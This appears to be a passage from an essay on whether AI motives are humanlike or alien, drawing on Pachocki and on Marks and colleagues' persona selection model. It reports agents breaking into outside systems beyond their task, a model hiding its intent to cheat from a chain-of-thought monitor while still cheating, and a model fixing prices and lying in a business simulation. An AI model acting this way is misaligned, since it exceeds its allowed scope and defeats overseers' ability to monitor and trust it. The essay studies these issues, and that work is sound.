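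A defender of the alien agent could say that it played a villain because it thought the training called for one. The experiments don't rule this out, but the same explanation would fit almost any result. Yudkowsky himself wrote at the time that he wouldn't have predicted the finding, and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far. If bad qualities come together in a model, good ones may too, and training a model to do one thing well might improve its conduct elsewhere.

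If a model gives a hostile answer 20 per cent of the time, a tester who asks once will miss the problem four times out of five. A tester who collects ten independent answers will see at least one hostile one about 89 per cent of the time. Few people change character from one answer to the next, though a person with a hidden grudge might also seem friendly in one conversation.

### Pachocki's argument

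In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as grown more than designed. Because it comes from such a different process, he argues, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would.

He distinguishes two things developers want. Goal alignment means an AI tries to do what someone has asked. Value alignment means it holds to general principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions conflict or nobody is watching. Value alignment is harder to test because it matters most in situations developers didn't think of.

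Pachocki sees a weakness in each of the two main ways of training for it. One is to reward a model for following a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works well on average, but it depends on the range of situations the training covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki notes that they kept to one boundary, against manipulating people into helping them, but did other things plainly outside their task. Most of us would find that combination odd in a person.

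The other approach relies on what the model learned from human writing. Developers can add stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, or draw out a decent character as the persona selection model describes. Pachocki worries that the character may not survive hard training afterwards. A model rewarded for achieving very difficult goals can learn to bend its good principles until they permit whatever works. This failure is familiar because people do it too.

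His argument doesn't establish that AI systems have alien values, nor does it depend on that claim. A developer who can't assume that a system shares our principles has to find out whether it does, even if the system turns out to be very humanlike. Marks and colleagues are more hopeful but share part of the concern. They expect that much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025.

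### What written reasoning can show

OpenAI's main way of checking how a model extends its principles has been to read its chain of thought. Pachocki says the company tries to reward results without rewarding or punishing the reasoning behind them, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. In 2025, OpenAI researchers showed that penalising a model for writing down its intention to cheat taught it to leave out the intention while continuing to cheat.

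Pachocki reports that this window is becoming less reliable, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing anything down. His evidence comes from OpenAI's internal tests, so outsiders can't easily judge how fast reliability is declining.

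A model's written reasoning has never been a complete record of how it reaches its answers. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. So reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

A confession is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded wanting to make paperclips, but they are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model was probably completing the text with the most obvious story. A detailed plan that an agent then carries out is much harder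 to dismiss, and people most need to catch that kind of reasoning.

### Strange but harmless, familiar but dangerous

How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, what it tends to do and what constrains it. Its strangeness directly affects only how well people can predict it. AlphaZero didn't learn to pursue victory by imitating people, but it isn't dangerous because it can only choose chess moves. The network that adds numbers using rotations is stranger still, and it is also harmless.

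Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with systems powerful enough to escape these limits. They think a world arranged to suit strange drives would probably not include us. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that alien motives needn't lead to disaster, and that flawed humanlike motives would be a problem too. An AI might follow instructions in every situation it actually meets, even if its reasons would baffle us. Safety then depends largely on whether developers can keep those situations close enough to the ones they have tested. That seems manageable for a system that books train tickets, but much less so for one that designs its own successors.

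A humanlike mind doesn't guarantee safety either. The hostile models in Betley's experiment were alarming because they resembled human villains. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, things real businesspeople have gone to prison for. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced panicky text while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when this happened.

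Some qualities that would make an AI safe are unusual in people. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being switched off or modified, ease with having no lasting memory, and an ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Developers who want these qualities may have to describe a new kind of character in the training data, since human writing contains few examples.

### How to tell the views apart

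One way to look for an agent behind the persona is to test the model outside ordinary conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format. The model continued with computer code, as though the request had come from the middle of a file. This is some evidence against a monster that always pursues its own goals, because the model behaved like a plain text predictor when nothing in the prompt cued the Assistant.

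Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model likes, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water, which it dislikes. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. In tests like this, the version before post-training usually gave each result a probability of around 50 per cent.

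The model was writing the user's words here, so the preference affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. Perhaps the network itself has preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's character influences everything the network writes. Better evidence for an agent behind the Assistant persona would be a preference that the Assistant doesn't share, that appears under many different personas, and that the model takes steps to satisfy.

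Even without such an agent, the Assistant might not explain everything. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, so a search for signs of lying inside the model might find nothing, even though the user would still be deceived. Pierucci and colleagues raise a similar problem for monitoring in general, since people can only look for categories they can specify.

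To tell a stable persona from role play without a player, researchers could regenerate the same reply many times and see what stays fixed. An honest person might word an answer differently each time but would still be honest. If a model's values changed as easily as the object it names in twenty questions, the persona would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Researchers can also examine the model's internals. In the experiment where Claude had to think of a sport and then name it, changing an internal pattern often changed which sport it was ready to name, so current models may sometimes settle on an answer before they give it.

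The persona selection model also has to be falsifiable. When a model writes that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that it is trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability, like an author who gets a fact wrong. This is reasonable, but the same explanation could be given for any strange behaviour, so it is convincing only if there is separate evidence that the model lacked the ability. In one case they discuss, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 is 8, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. It could plainly do the sum, so Marks and colleagues have to suppose instead that it had conflicting predictions of how the Assistant would answer.

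Researchers could test whether mental vocabulary helps predict what a model will do. They would train a model on a new habit and have two groups predict its behaviour in situations that neither had seen. One group would reason about the kind of character who has that habit, and the other would use only measurements of the training data and the network. If the first group never did better, talk of characters would be unnecessary. If the first group did better for ordinary chatbots but not for systems that had spent most of their training pursuing difficult goals, that would suggest that such training makes a model less like the human characters it started with. Marks and colleagues list how to detect such a change as an open question.
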